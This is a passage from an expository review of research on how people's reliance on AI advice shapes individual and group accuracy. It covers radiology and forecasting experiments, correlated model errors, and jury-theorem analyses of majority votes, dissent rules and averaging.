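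Estimating these rates for one person takes many cases of both kinds. Suppose everyone in a group follows wrong advice 20% of the time, and a researcher gives each of them ten pieces of it. About one person in nine will follow none of it, and about one in eight will follow four or more. A small experiment can therefore make some people look careful and others gullible when the differences between them are due to chance.

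### How large and how stable the differences are

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI model published in 2019. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average.

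This happened because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was near the middle of the scale. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to radiologists giving the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treating its prediction as separate evidence although it came from the same X-ray. If a misleading shadow fools both the radiologist and the AI, treating the prediction as separate evidence will make her more confident in a wrong answer.

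The study by Yu, Moehring and their co-authors uses data on 140 radiologists from the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence, but it looks at individuals. The radiologists rated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100. Averaged over 15 kinds of finding, the effect of AI help on individual radiologists' estimates ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. On the simple question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, the range was wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

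Some of that spread is due to luck. Yu and colleagues adjusted for this by pulling each radiologist's result towards the average, then split the radiologists into those who had benefited more and less than the median. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36. Sorting people by the same result that is then compared will always produce a gap, but the adjustment makes it less likely that chance explains all of it. These differences are small compared with those in unaided skill, where the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

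The AI's accuracy had a much larger effect. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' view, the radiologists' error shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 17 points. Such large mistakes were rare (only 371 readings), so an average over all cases barely reflects how people respond to them. A radiologist who benefits from the AI overall may still accept its worst errors.

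It is harder to establish whether people keep the same habits. In the age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues found no clear change in updating between early and late rounds, but individuals could still have changed in opposite directions. Their model predictions are better evidence of stability. They fitted their models to 70% of the rounds and tested them on the rest. Fitting the best model separately to each person, rather than once to everybody, roughly halved its squared error on the test rounds. People must therefore have differed in ways that carried over from some rounds to others. But all the rounds came from a single session of about 40 minutes, with one task and one AI system.

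Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether radiologists got better at using the AI with practice, because the experiment presented its conditions in random order. A hospital that measured its staff's reliance on the AI only once would not know whether the results would hold over time or for the next version of the software.

### Who resists wrong advice?

Expertise is the obvious possible explanation for why people use AI advice differently. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim, Schramm and their co-authors, false AI findings swayed the three least experienced readers but not the three most experienced. With only three readers in each group, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training.

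The larger radiology experiment found nothing comparable for the overall effect of AI. Years of experience, specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist would gain or lose. When Yu and colleagues combined all three to predict who would benefit more, the group expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other group by 0.09. Accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict the benefit either.

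Yu and colleagues also show how a study can mistakenly find that weaker radiologists benefit more from AI. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better the next time, with or without AI. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes weak readers seem to benefit most if researchers use the same X-rays to measure both unaided skill and improvement. When Yu and colleagues analysed their data this way, they found a strong link between poor unaided accuracy and benefit from AI. The link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate sets of X-rays for the two measurements.

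*Beyond AI advice* addresses resistance more directly, because it separates correct from wrong advice. In five of the experiments, people had judged the same cases with and without AI, and the researchers sorted them into high, middle and low performers by their unaided accuracy. They found no systematic difference between high and low performers in either d′ or c. Low performers had more to gain from advice but were not consistently more willing to take it. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer produced no clear pattern either.

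In 2013, Povyakalo, Alberdi, Strigini and Ayton reanalysed a British mammography trial of computer-aided detection, pre-deep-learning software that marked suspicious spots on the image. The software had helped less skilled readers find the easier cancers but hindered the most skilled readers on the difficult ones. One plausible reason is that readers take the absence of a mark as reassurance. Modern systems miss different cancers and display their results differently, so the size of the effect may differ. Still, the best unaided readers may not remain the best check on an AI once they can see its output.

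Studies of other medical tasks don't settle how seniority affects doctors' use of AI advice. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography studies, found no significant improvement from AI help for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found no significant effect of seniority on accuracy with AI until the analysis accounted for scan type, after which senior doctors did better. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the least experienced radiologists improved most, but the overall gain, from 75.4% to 78.3%, was not statistically significant. All three measured accuracy with AI help across all cases, and a senior doctor can score higher simply by being better at the task.

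On average, people who are more confident in their own estimates move less towards the AI's advice. Kovach and colleagues asked participants at the end how confident they had been in their first estimates. Those who rated their confidence 20 points higher on a 100-point scale had given the AI about 0.06 less weight, and the average weight was 0.34. (This weight measures how far a person moves towards the nearest estimate that she thinks fits the recommendation, so it differs slightly from *w*.) The 32 participants who never changed an estimate resisted all the wrong advice, but only 61% of their answers were right. They were no more accurate at the start than everyone else, and they were not significantly more confident or more doubtful about the AI.

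AI predictions helped the radiologists on cases where they had been unsure and hurt them where they had been confident that a finding was absent. This would support following the AI only when unsure, but regression to the mean could account for part of the pattern, because Agarwal and colleagues appear to have sorted the cases by the same unaided readings they used for comparison.

Beliefs about the AI matter in a similar way. In the age-guessing experiment, participants who rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher gave it about 0.07 more weight. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, overall and for each age group, and this made little difference to how they updated their guesses. It was a weak test of whether beliefs matter, because the two halves ended up rating the AI's overall accuracy almost the same, at 68% and 67%.

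People also updated in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. After an "over 21" recommendation, people on average stopped moving once their own estimate was above 62%, whether the recommendation was correct or incorrect. People with more trust in the AI probably moved further towards both its right and wrong answers.

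## The argument that varied responses protect a group

If people follow AI advice to different degrees, some of them will escape its errors, and the group may be able to use their answers to correct the mistake. This argument has four premises:

1. The AI sometimes gives many people the same wrong answer.
2. People differ in whether, and how far, they follow it.
3. Those who depart from a wrong answer are right often enough.
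4. The aggregation rule uses their answers.

All four conditions must hold on the same case. What counts as "often enough" depends on the rule, because a majority vote needs far more correct answers than a rule where one objection triggers a second look. The numbers in the worked examples are invented to show how the conditions interact, and aren't estimates of how real groups perform.

### Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

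A program that marks mammograms gives the same output to every doctor who opens the same image. A chatbot can give different users different answers to the same question, but if it is wrong eight times in ten, it will still mislead most of them.

One objection is that people use different AI systems. If one doctor's system fails where another's succeeds, this variety could protect the group whatever the doctors' habits are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models make the same mistakes, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions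 had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Switching from one leading system to another may therefore be a weak remedy. Some of the agreement could come from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone, including people. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, which is what matters for yes-or-no decisions because two wrong answers are always the same.

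*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By Zou and colleagues' formula, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

But the correlation probably exaggerates how much the models share particular flaws. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when something unexpected happens. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

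A shared error also does no harm if people ignore it. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers of three AI models, but they also moved towards what eventually happened, and after adjusting for this Spiro found no significant movement towards the models' answers. This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It measured the crowd's forecasts only about two months after the launch, before the three models existed. The crowd's average squared error was also about half that of the best model, so its members had good reason to ignore AI forecasts.

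### How many followers can a majority survive?

Suppose the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question. A share *f* of the group adopts its answer, and the rest judge for themselves and are right with probability *q*. The expected share of correct votes is then:

(1 − f) × q

If people judge independently, the majority of a large group is right only if this share exceeds one half. If *q* is 0.8, *f* must be below 0.375, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If *q* is one half or less, the majority can't be relied on to correct the AI even if nobody follows it.

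Small groups don't switch so sharply from success to failure. When the AI is wrong, five independent voters with a *q* of 0.8 reach the right answer 94% of the time if none of them follows it. They succeed about 61% of the time if each has a 30% chance of following it, and about 19% of the time if each has a 60% chance. Even under the limit, a small group's vote can be unreliable. When *f* is 0.3, only 56% of votes are right on average, and a group needs about 110 voters for its majority to be right 90% of the time.

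The idea of measuring influence by the chance that a voter copies someone else is several decades old. Grofman, Owen and Feld used it in 1983, six years before the leader model of Boland, Proschan and Tong. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, proved a more general theorem. They write Δp for the smallest gap between voters' average chance of privately approving the correct answer and their average chance of approving any wrong one. A large group finds the truth if the chance of following the leader stays below:

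Δp / (1 + Δp)

A voter with a *q* of 0.8 has an 80% chance of picking the right answer and a 20% chance of picking the wrong one. The gap is 0.6 and the limit is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, as before. The theorem allows voters to differ in skill, and some may do worse than chance.

The limit doesn't depend on how often the leader is right, because a good record doesn't make her any easier to outvote when she is wrong. Karge and colleagues separately treat the cases where she is right and where she is wrong, and assume that voters' private judgments are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The mathematics of independent votes is therefore still useful when voters share a common influence. Estlund (1994) likewise argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders doesn't easily rule independence in or out.

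When people ignore the AI more often, the group avoids more of the AI's errors but loses some correct answers in cases where the AI is right. The table shows this trade-off for five independent voters who are each right 80% of the time on their own, whether or not the AI is right. The AI is wrong in 10% of cases.

| Each voter's chance of following the AI | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right when the AI is right | Majority right overall |
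|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 94.2% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 98% | 94.1% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |

Partial reliance on the AI beats complete reliance here, but ignoring the AI works about as well as partial reliance, even though the AI is more accurate than any member of the group. Giving members the best chance of following the AI, about 0.15, raises overall accuracy only to 94.7%. The unaided group does well because its members' errors are independent. If members tended to fail on the same cases, voting would help them less and the AI would be more useful.

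### Differences in reliance may cancel out

The vote condition includes the average level of reliance but not how much people differ in their reliance. Suppose half of a group always follow the AI and the other half never do. If *q* is 0.8, then when the AI is wrong, none of the followers and 80% of the rest are right, so the expected share of correct votes is 40%. If everyone instead follows the AI half the time, each person has a 0.5 × 0.8 chance of being right, so the expected share is also 40%. Since this is less than a majority, a large group of either kind will usually fail.

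Fixed habits do matter in small groups. They make the number of correct votes more predictable, which hurts the group when the expected share of correct votes is below one half and helps when it is above. Ten people split evenly into constant followers and constant refusers can never produce the six correct votes needed to outvote a wrong AI, while ten people who each follow it half the time do so 17% of the time. When people rely on the AI less, fixed habits do better. Three constant followers and seven constant refusers outvote a wrong AI 58% of the time, compared with 53% for ten people who each follow it 30% of the time.

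This is a serious problem for the argument. People differ in how they use AI, and some participants in the age-guessing experiment never changed an estimate, but those differences alone do not improve a large vote. Karge and colleagues assume that every voter is equally likely to follow the leader, and leave a mix of "gullible" and "stubborn" voters to future work.

Such a mix can help if the voters who ignore the AI are also better at the cases it gets wrong. Suppose 40% of a large group always follow the AI, 60% never do, and the average *q* is 0.8. If both groups have the same *q*, 48% of votes are right when the AI is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. If those who ignore the AI have a *q* of 0.9 and the followers would have had 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but 54% of votes are right and so is the majority. If those who ignore the AI have a *q* of 0.7 and the followers would have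 had 0.95, only 42% of votes are right.

In general, when each person has their own *f* and *q*, the expected share of correct votes is:

(1 − mean f) × (mean q) − covariance of f and q

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their products minus the product of their averages. It is positive if people who are high on one tend to be high on the other. A varied group therefore does better than a uniform one with the same averages if the people who rely most on the AI would have been the least able to correct it.

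Existing experiments give little reason to expect this pattern, since the more skilled people in *Beyond AI advice* were not consistently more reluctant to take advice. But a group doesn't need fixed sets of experts and novices, because the *f* in the vote condition applies only when the AI is wrong. If everyone follows 90% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, *f* is 0.3, and the group stays under the limit while keeping most of the AI's help.

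### Averages depend on who keeps their own estimate

A similar result holds when people estimate a quantity and the group averages their answers. Let *h* be the error of a person's unaided estimate, *a* the AI's error, and *w* the weight she gives the AI. Her final error is:

(1 − w)h + wa = h − wh + wa

To find the group's error, average each term over everyone. The average of *wh* equals the mean of *w* times the mean of *h*, plus the covariance of the two. Substituting this gives:

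group error = (mean w) × a + (1 − mean w) × (mean h) − covariance of w and h

The first two terms are what the group would get if everyone gave the AI the average weight. Differences in reliance affect the result only through the covariance.

The four people who guessed 80, 95, 110 and 135 when the true value was 100 had unaided errors of −20, −5, 10 and 35, so their average was 5 too high. An AI then told them all that the value was 120, which is 20 too high.

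| Weights given to the AI, in order of guess | Final estimates | Mean individual squared error | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 80, 95, 110, 135 | 437.5 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 100, 107.5, 115, 127.5 | 259.4 | 12.5 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 80, 107.5, 115, 120 | 270.3 | 5.6 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 120, 107.5, 115, 135 | 476.6 | 19.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 80, 95, 110, 120 | 231.3 | 1.25 |

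When everyone moves halfway towards the AI, their average squared error drops from 437.5 to 259.4, but the group's error rises from 5 to 12.5. Atwell and Twyman describe a race between individual accuracy and diversity, and here the group lost more diversity than its members gained in accuracy. An organisation that measured only the individual accuracy of its staff would count this as a success.

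The next two rows have the same average weight of 0.5. When the person who guessed 80 ignores the AI and the person who guessed 135 adopts its answer, the covariance is 6.875 and the group's error falls from 12.5 to about 5.6. When these two people swap responses, the covariance is −6.875 and the error rises to about 19.4. The responses are equally varied in both cases, so variety can help or harm the group depending on who relies on the AI.

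The person who guessed 80 improves the group's average because her estimate is too low while the AI's is too high. She is the second least accurate of the four, so she would be a poor choice if the group wanted a single expert. A sceptic doesn't have to be especially accurate to improve an average, but her error has to offset the AI's.

The last row shows that even a wrong AI can make a group more accurate. Only the person who guessed 135 adopts the AI's answer, which is closer to the truth than her own. The group's error falls from 5 without the AI to 1.25 with it.

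This does not tell the group which weights to use, because the best arrangement depends on the direction of the AI's error. If the AI had said 80 instead of 120, the weights 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would have left the average 14.4 too low, while the reversed weights would have left it only 0.6 too low. In a large group where members' reliance on the AI is unrelated to the direction of their own errors, the covariance will be close to zero, and the group will do no better than if everyone gave the AI the same weight.

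### Are the people who depart from the AI right?

A vote can be right when the AI is wrong only if people would have been right without the AI, and *Beyond AI advice* gives some reason to doubt that they would. Its tiebreakers answered without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The 47% figure covers only cases that the first person got right, so it excludes AI errors that everybody would have missed. If *q* were 47%, a large vote would fail on the AI's errors even if nobody had followed the AI.

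People who had already found the right answer kept it in 80% of cases when given wrong advice. For a majority vote in a large group to succeed, more than half the group must find the right answer and then keep it. If 80% keep it, more than 62.5% must have found it first, since 0.625 × 0.8 is one half.

People and AI systems can fail on the same cases without influencing each other. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how causally independent votes can be wrong together because they have common causes. For example, ten doctors in separate rooms and an AI may all examine the same scan. If a tumour on it looks like healthy tissue, a doctor who rejects the AI's advice can still miss it.

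The entry also describes a tension between accuracy and independence that affects any calculation with a single *q*. Over a broad class of cases, people may be right more often than not, but their errors aren't independent because some cases mislead nearly everyone. Holding the misleading features of one case fixed can make the remaining errors independent, but people may then be wrong more often than not. The AI's errors are likely to include both easy and misleading cases.

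Suppose *q* is 0.8 and each person follows the AI 45% of the time. If every AI error is equally easy to catch, 44% of votes are right on average, and a large group's majority vote fails on every error. If instead everyone who looks catches the same four errors in five and nobody catches the fifth, *q* is still 0.8, but 55% of votes are right on the catchable errors. The majority vote then corrects those errors and fails on the rest. Shared blind spots therefore don't always make a vote less accurate, but they limit its accuracy however many voters are added.

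The best reply to the 47% figure is that it pools tasks as different as spotting faked videos and diagnosing skin cancer. The mammography and chest X-ray experiments found a wide range of values for *q* within a single field. If *q* is 97%, as it was for radiologists on the cancers given made-up normal results, a large independent vote could still be right with almost half its members following the AI. If *q* is 71%, as it was for NHS readers on the cancers the AI missed, the limit is just under 30%. For the false alarms in those two experiments, *q* was 49% and 21%, so a large vote would probably fail even if nobody followed the AI. These values come from small sets of selected images, but they make it plausible that a group could correct one kind of AI error and miss another.

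In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion, that the success of combining separate answers from people and AI appears to depend on their errors being uncorrelated. Answering without the AI's advice helps little if people would have made the same mistake as the AI anyway, and how often they would depends on the task and their skill.

### When one dissenter is enough

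A group can reach the wrong answer even when some of its members have the right one. If eight people follow a wrong AI and two correctly reject its answer, a majority vote adopts the AI's answer. People make some decisions separately, with no rule for combining their choices, but varied responses may still spread the losses.

Weighting votes by confidence could help if people who blindly follow the AI feel less sure than those who have checked. But *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) argues that a misleading AI can corrupt people's confidence along with their answers. Majority and confidence-weighted rules both assume that what people report is a reliable sign of the truth, so an AI that leaves several people confidently wrong undermines both.

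Another option is for the group to accept the AI's answer by default but review it if anyone disagrees. Suppose ten people each follow the AI 80% of the time and judge independently the rest of the time. Their independent judgments are right in 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 90% of the cases it gets right.

On an AI error, each person has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of giving the right answer. A majority would correct only about one such error in 7,000. The chance that at least one person dissents is much higher:

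1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Each person has a 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, chance of wrongly disagreeing with the AI on a case it gets right. At least one of the ten people does so in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, of these cases.

If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, 1,000 cases contain 100 errors, and 65 of those errors trigger an alarm. The 900 correct answers trigger about 165 more alarms, so only 65 of the 230 alarms, or 28%, correspond to actual errors. When there is no alarm, the AI is wrong in about 4.5% of cases, compared with 10% overall.

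The group could reduce false alarms by waiting for two dissenters. About 64% of alarms would then be real, but the group would catch only 26 of the 100 errors. If exactly two of the ten people dissent, the AI has a 58% chance of being wrong, even though the other eight support its answer. Most of those eight probably just repeated it. By contrast, if ten independent voters who are each right 70% of the time split eight to two, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the larger side would be right more than 99% of the time.

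Differences between people help more under this rule than in a large vote. Suppose two of the ten never follow the AI and the other eight always do. Average reliance is still 80%, but the group now catches 75% of the AI's errors instead of 65%, while false alarms rise only from 18% to 19% of correct answers. The group catches more errors because the two who never follow the AI examine every case themselves, whereas ten people who each follow it most of the time will sometimes all follow it on the same case.

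Alarms are also less reliable when people share blind spots. Suppose everyone who judged for themselves would catch the same half of the AI's errors and miss the other half. Ten people who each follow the AI 80% of the time would then raise an alarm on only 45% of its errors. Adding more people could not raise this above 50%.

The main objection to using dissent in this way is that capable groups often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often panels of independent, equally accurate advisers split, with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be correct, yet the panel splits about 61% of the time. They had AI panels in mind, but the calculation applies equally to people.

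Sasahara and colleagues also point out that a split alone isn't enough to tell which side is right, and that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. The size of the majority is informative, though. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. An organisation therefore needs some idea of how often its staff follow the AI, and how often they dissent when it is right, before it can interpret their disagreements.

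People may also respond badly to disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments with panels of three or five AI advisers, in which visible disagreement could make people rely less on the panel's majority without making their decisions more accurate. If managers react to a human dissenter in the same way, the dissent may only make them distrust a correct answer.

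In the example, the group has to recheck about three and a half cases for every AI error it flags. The false alarms may be acceptable if the error is a missed cancer, but too much work if it is a misfiled invoice. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that systems that merge several answers into one keep a minority warning visible if it points to a potentially serious risk.

The second look must also be more accurate than the first. Suppose another person of the same skill reviews each of the 230 alarms without AI and has the final say. She would correct about half of the 65 real errors but overturn about 16 of the AI's correct answers. Including the 35 errors that nobody flagged, about 84 of every 1,000 decisions would be wrong, compared with 100 if everyone had accepted the AI's answer. A follow-up test that always gave the right answer would leave only the 35 unflagged errors.

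## How shared AI advice makes people's errors alike

When several people move their estimates towards the same AI answer, the group's average includes that answer once for every person who used it. The group can lose accuracy even when each person is making sensible use of a good adviser. For example, when the four guessers moved halfway towards the AI's number, their individual errors shrank but their average got worse.

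### One opinion counted many times

*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, traces the problem to a conflict between what is good for one expert forecaster and what is good for the group. Each expert uses the AI forecast because it is valuable to them, so the average of their forecasts gives the AI's opinion too much weight.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity. Their errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ². The AI's error is independent of theirs and has variance σ²/k, so a higher *k* means a more accurate AI. A person who weighs the two estimates by their accuracy gives the AI a weight of k/(k + 1), and her expected squared error falls from σ² to σ²/(k + 1). If everyone does this and the group averages the results, the expected squared errors are:

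group with AI advice = σ² × (k + 1/n) / (k + 1)²

group without advice = σ² / n

Averaging over more people shrinks the human part of the error but not the AI's part, because everyone shares it. If the AI is as accurate as one person (k = 1) and there are ten people, advice halves each person's expected squared error but raises the group's from 0.1σ² to 0.275σ². The AI's estimate gets half of the total weight, although it should get only an eleventh as one of eleven equally good sources.

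Groups with and without AI advice are equally accurate when n = k + 2, where n is the number of people and k is a person's expected squared error divided by the AI's. If the AI is as accurate as one person, a pair does better with advice, three people do equally well either way, and four or more do better without it. If the AI's expected squared error is a quarter of a person's, six people do equally well either way. With a more accurate AI, a group must therefore be larger to do better without advice, but a large enough group still will.

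This result depends heavily on people's errors being independent. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, no unaided group, however large, can get its expected squared error below ρσ². With k = 1 and a ρ of 0.1, the unaided group is still more accurate than the advised one if it has at least four people. With a ρ of 0.3 it needs more than 21 people, and with a ρ of one third or more it is always less accurate. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so even in this simple model the advice could harm a group of four or help a group of twenty, depending on ρ.

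The INSEAD paper proposes a correction for the overcounting. The organisation records everyone's estimates before and after they see the AI's forecast, then shifts the final average towards the initial one, or away from it if people have relied too little on the AI. For the ten people above, the best forecast lies 82% of the way back to the initial average. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the AI alone, the unaided crowd and the AI-assisted crowd, and often more accurate.

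### Why larger groups have more to lose

Votes have the same problem. Suppose an AI is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions, and people working alone are right on 70%, independently of one another and of the AI. Suppose also that each person who can see the AI's answer adopts it 70% of the time and otherwise judges alone.

| Number of voters | Majority right without advice | Majority right with advice |
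|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 85.4% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.2% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 85% |

AI advice makes one person much more accurate and a group of five slightly more accurate, but it makes a group of seven less accurate. A large group that gets the advice is right almost exactly as often as the AI, so its members' own judgments add almost nothing.

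Fügener, Grahl, Gupta and Ketter (2021) used an analytical model, experiments and a simulation to study this loss of "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In the example above, the AI is wrong and a person working alone is right on 10.5% of all questions (15% × 70%). With advice, this share falls to about 3%, even though the person's overall accuracy rises by more than ten percentage points.

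In their experiments, too, individual accuracy improved, but people's choices became more alike and unique human knowledge declined. They compared people working with AI to "Borgs", cyborgs that perform well but have no individuality. When they used the experimental data to simulate groups, those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it.

This is the most direct evidence that advice that helps individuals can make a crowd less accurate, although the comparison between groups comes from a simulation. How well the result applies to other tasks depends on how independent people's errors are on those tasks. In the earlier example, one case in six misled most people, so even a very large unaided group was right only 83% of the time. If the AI in the table advised those people, and it erred equally often on easy and misleading cases, the advised group would be more accurate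 than the unaided one at every size.

*Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making* (Walzner, Fügener and Gupta, 2022) uses a theoretical model and numerical experiments to show that, as a crowd grows, wrong advice does more harm relative to the benefit of correct advice. The table's assumptions give the same pattern. Correct AI advice raises one person's accuracy by 21 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 49. For a majority vote of eleven people, the gain is only 8 points and the loss is 91. The group is very likely to be right without advice, so correct advice can improve its accuracy only slightly, while wrong advice can overturn a correct vote.

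In this example, the AI therefore has to be right more than 70% of the time to help one person, but more than 92% of the time to help a crowd of eleven. Walzner and colleagues conclude that larger crowds should receive less advice. In an image classification experiment, they adjusted the amount of advice to the size of the crowd, which reduced the harm from wrong advice and made the crowd more accurate.

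### AI help that made errors less alike

AI use can also have the opposite effect on a group. In *Tool and tutor?* (later retitled *Tool and Trainer?*), He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees, who were new to radiology, all attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases. They then judged whether lung nodules on 30 CT scans were cancerous, and half of the scans showed cancer. The AI outlined the nodule and gave a probability of cancer. With a 50% cutoff, it was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

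The second experiment had three groups of 80. One never had AI help. Another had it only for the first 15 scans. During the workshop, the third saw a version of the AI's output that left out the nodule measurements, and it had no AI help with the scans. The researchers compared the groups on the last 15 scans, which everyone judged unaided.

They then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took a majority vote on each scan. The trainees didn't meet. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated how often the committees would be right if members kept their individual accuracy but made errors independently. The last column of the table shows the committees' actual gain over individuals divided by the gain that independent errors would have produced.

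| Group | Individuals right | Committees right | Independence benchmark | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 45% |
| AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 68% |
| Reduced AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 39% |

All three groups fell short of the benchmark because their members tended to misread the same scans. The group without AI fell short too, so this can happen without shared advice. The hospital's panel had chosen a mix of easy, medium and hard scans, and many people can misread the same hard scan. The benchmark doesn't account for differences in difficulty, because it gives a trainee who is right 78% of the time a 78% chance of being right on every scan.

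He and colleagues also counted how many other members of the group had made each error. A more accurate group has fewer errors to share, which lowers this count, so it should be compared with the group's error rate. When a trainee in the group without AI misread a scan, about 40% of the others had misread it too, although the average error rate was 22%. The figures were 23% and 12% in the group that had AI help at first, and 37% and 18% in the workshop group.

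A rough error correlation follows from these figures if all members of a group are treated as equally accurate:

error correlation ≈ (overlap − error rate) / (1 − error rate)

This gives about 0.23 without AI, 0.12 after early AI help and 0.24 after AI in the workshop. The trainees who had used the AI on the first 15 scans were more accurate than the control group and less likely to fail together. But they had no AI on the scored scans, so this comparison can't show what happens when trainees see a wrong AI answer.

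The first experiment had four groups of 84 trainees: one with no AI, one with AI only in the workshop, one with AI only while judging all 30 scans, and one with AI for both. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and committees 70.5%. With AI only for the scans, individuals were right 75.5% of the time and committees 82.6%. With AI for both, individuals reached 81.3% and committees 88.8%. The approximate error correlation was 0.36 without AI and just under 0.1 in both groups that had AI for the scans.

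The AI created few shared errors because the trainees often rejected its wrong answers. On the five scans it got wrong, trainees who had the AI only while judging the scans were correct 67% of the time, and those who also had it in the workshop were correct 66% of the time. Both figures are above 50%, the level above which a majority vote of many independent people is likely to be right. On the other 25 scans, the AI may have kept many trainees from making the same mistake.

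The wrong advice may have been unusually easy to reject, though. The trainees saw a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer, and an output of 45% for a scan that shows cancer counts as wrong advice even though it gives little reason to dismiss the scan. The trainees could also still see the scan, and the best performers won money. A person who asks a chatbot for an answer may have much less to check it against.

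The better overall accuracy also hid a change in the kind of error. Having AI only while judging the scans cut the committees' false alarms from 41.5% of benign scans to 13.2%, compared with having no AI, but raised the share of cancers they missed from 17.5% to 21.6%. Only the group with AI in both phases made fewer errors of both kinds, missing 9.1% of cancers.

AI in the workshop had a less clear effect on errors. He and colleagues conclude that it makes novices' errors more alike while improving their individual judgment. In the first experiment, committees of trainees who had AI only in the workshop achieved a smaller share of the possible gain than those without AI (26% against 35%), but their approximate error correlation was lower (0.29 against 0.36). The two measures can conflict because a committee of three fails whenever at least two members are wrong, and how often that happens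 depends on how the shared errors are spread over the scans as well as on their average overlap. Although AI in training made voting somewhat less useful than it could have been, the committees still became more accurate in both experiments, from 70.5% to 73.3% in the first and from 82.1% to 86.1% in the second.

### Have forecasters become more alike?

Forecasting is another way to test this, because many people answer the same questions and the outcomes are later known. In *AI-augmented predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant based on a language model to consult throughout. The more advanced assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group, whose assistant was a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that AI help harms the crowd's predictions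 by making them less diverse.

Six questions are enough to show that individuals improved, but they give little evidence of how often a crowd fails, no matter how many people answer them. One question with extreme results strongly affected even the individual gains. Without that question, the improvement from one assistant was 41%.

Spiro found no significant movement of the Metaculus crowd towards AI answers. His study covered more questions but didn't control who used AI. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth, he estimated that the crowd had closed about 2% of the gap between its forecast and the models', though the data were compatible with anything from a 3% movement away from the models to a 7% movement towards them. The spread of the crowd's forecasts across questions hadn't changed noticeably either.

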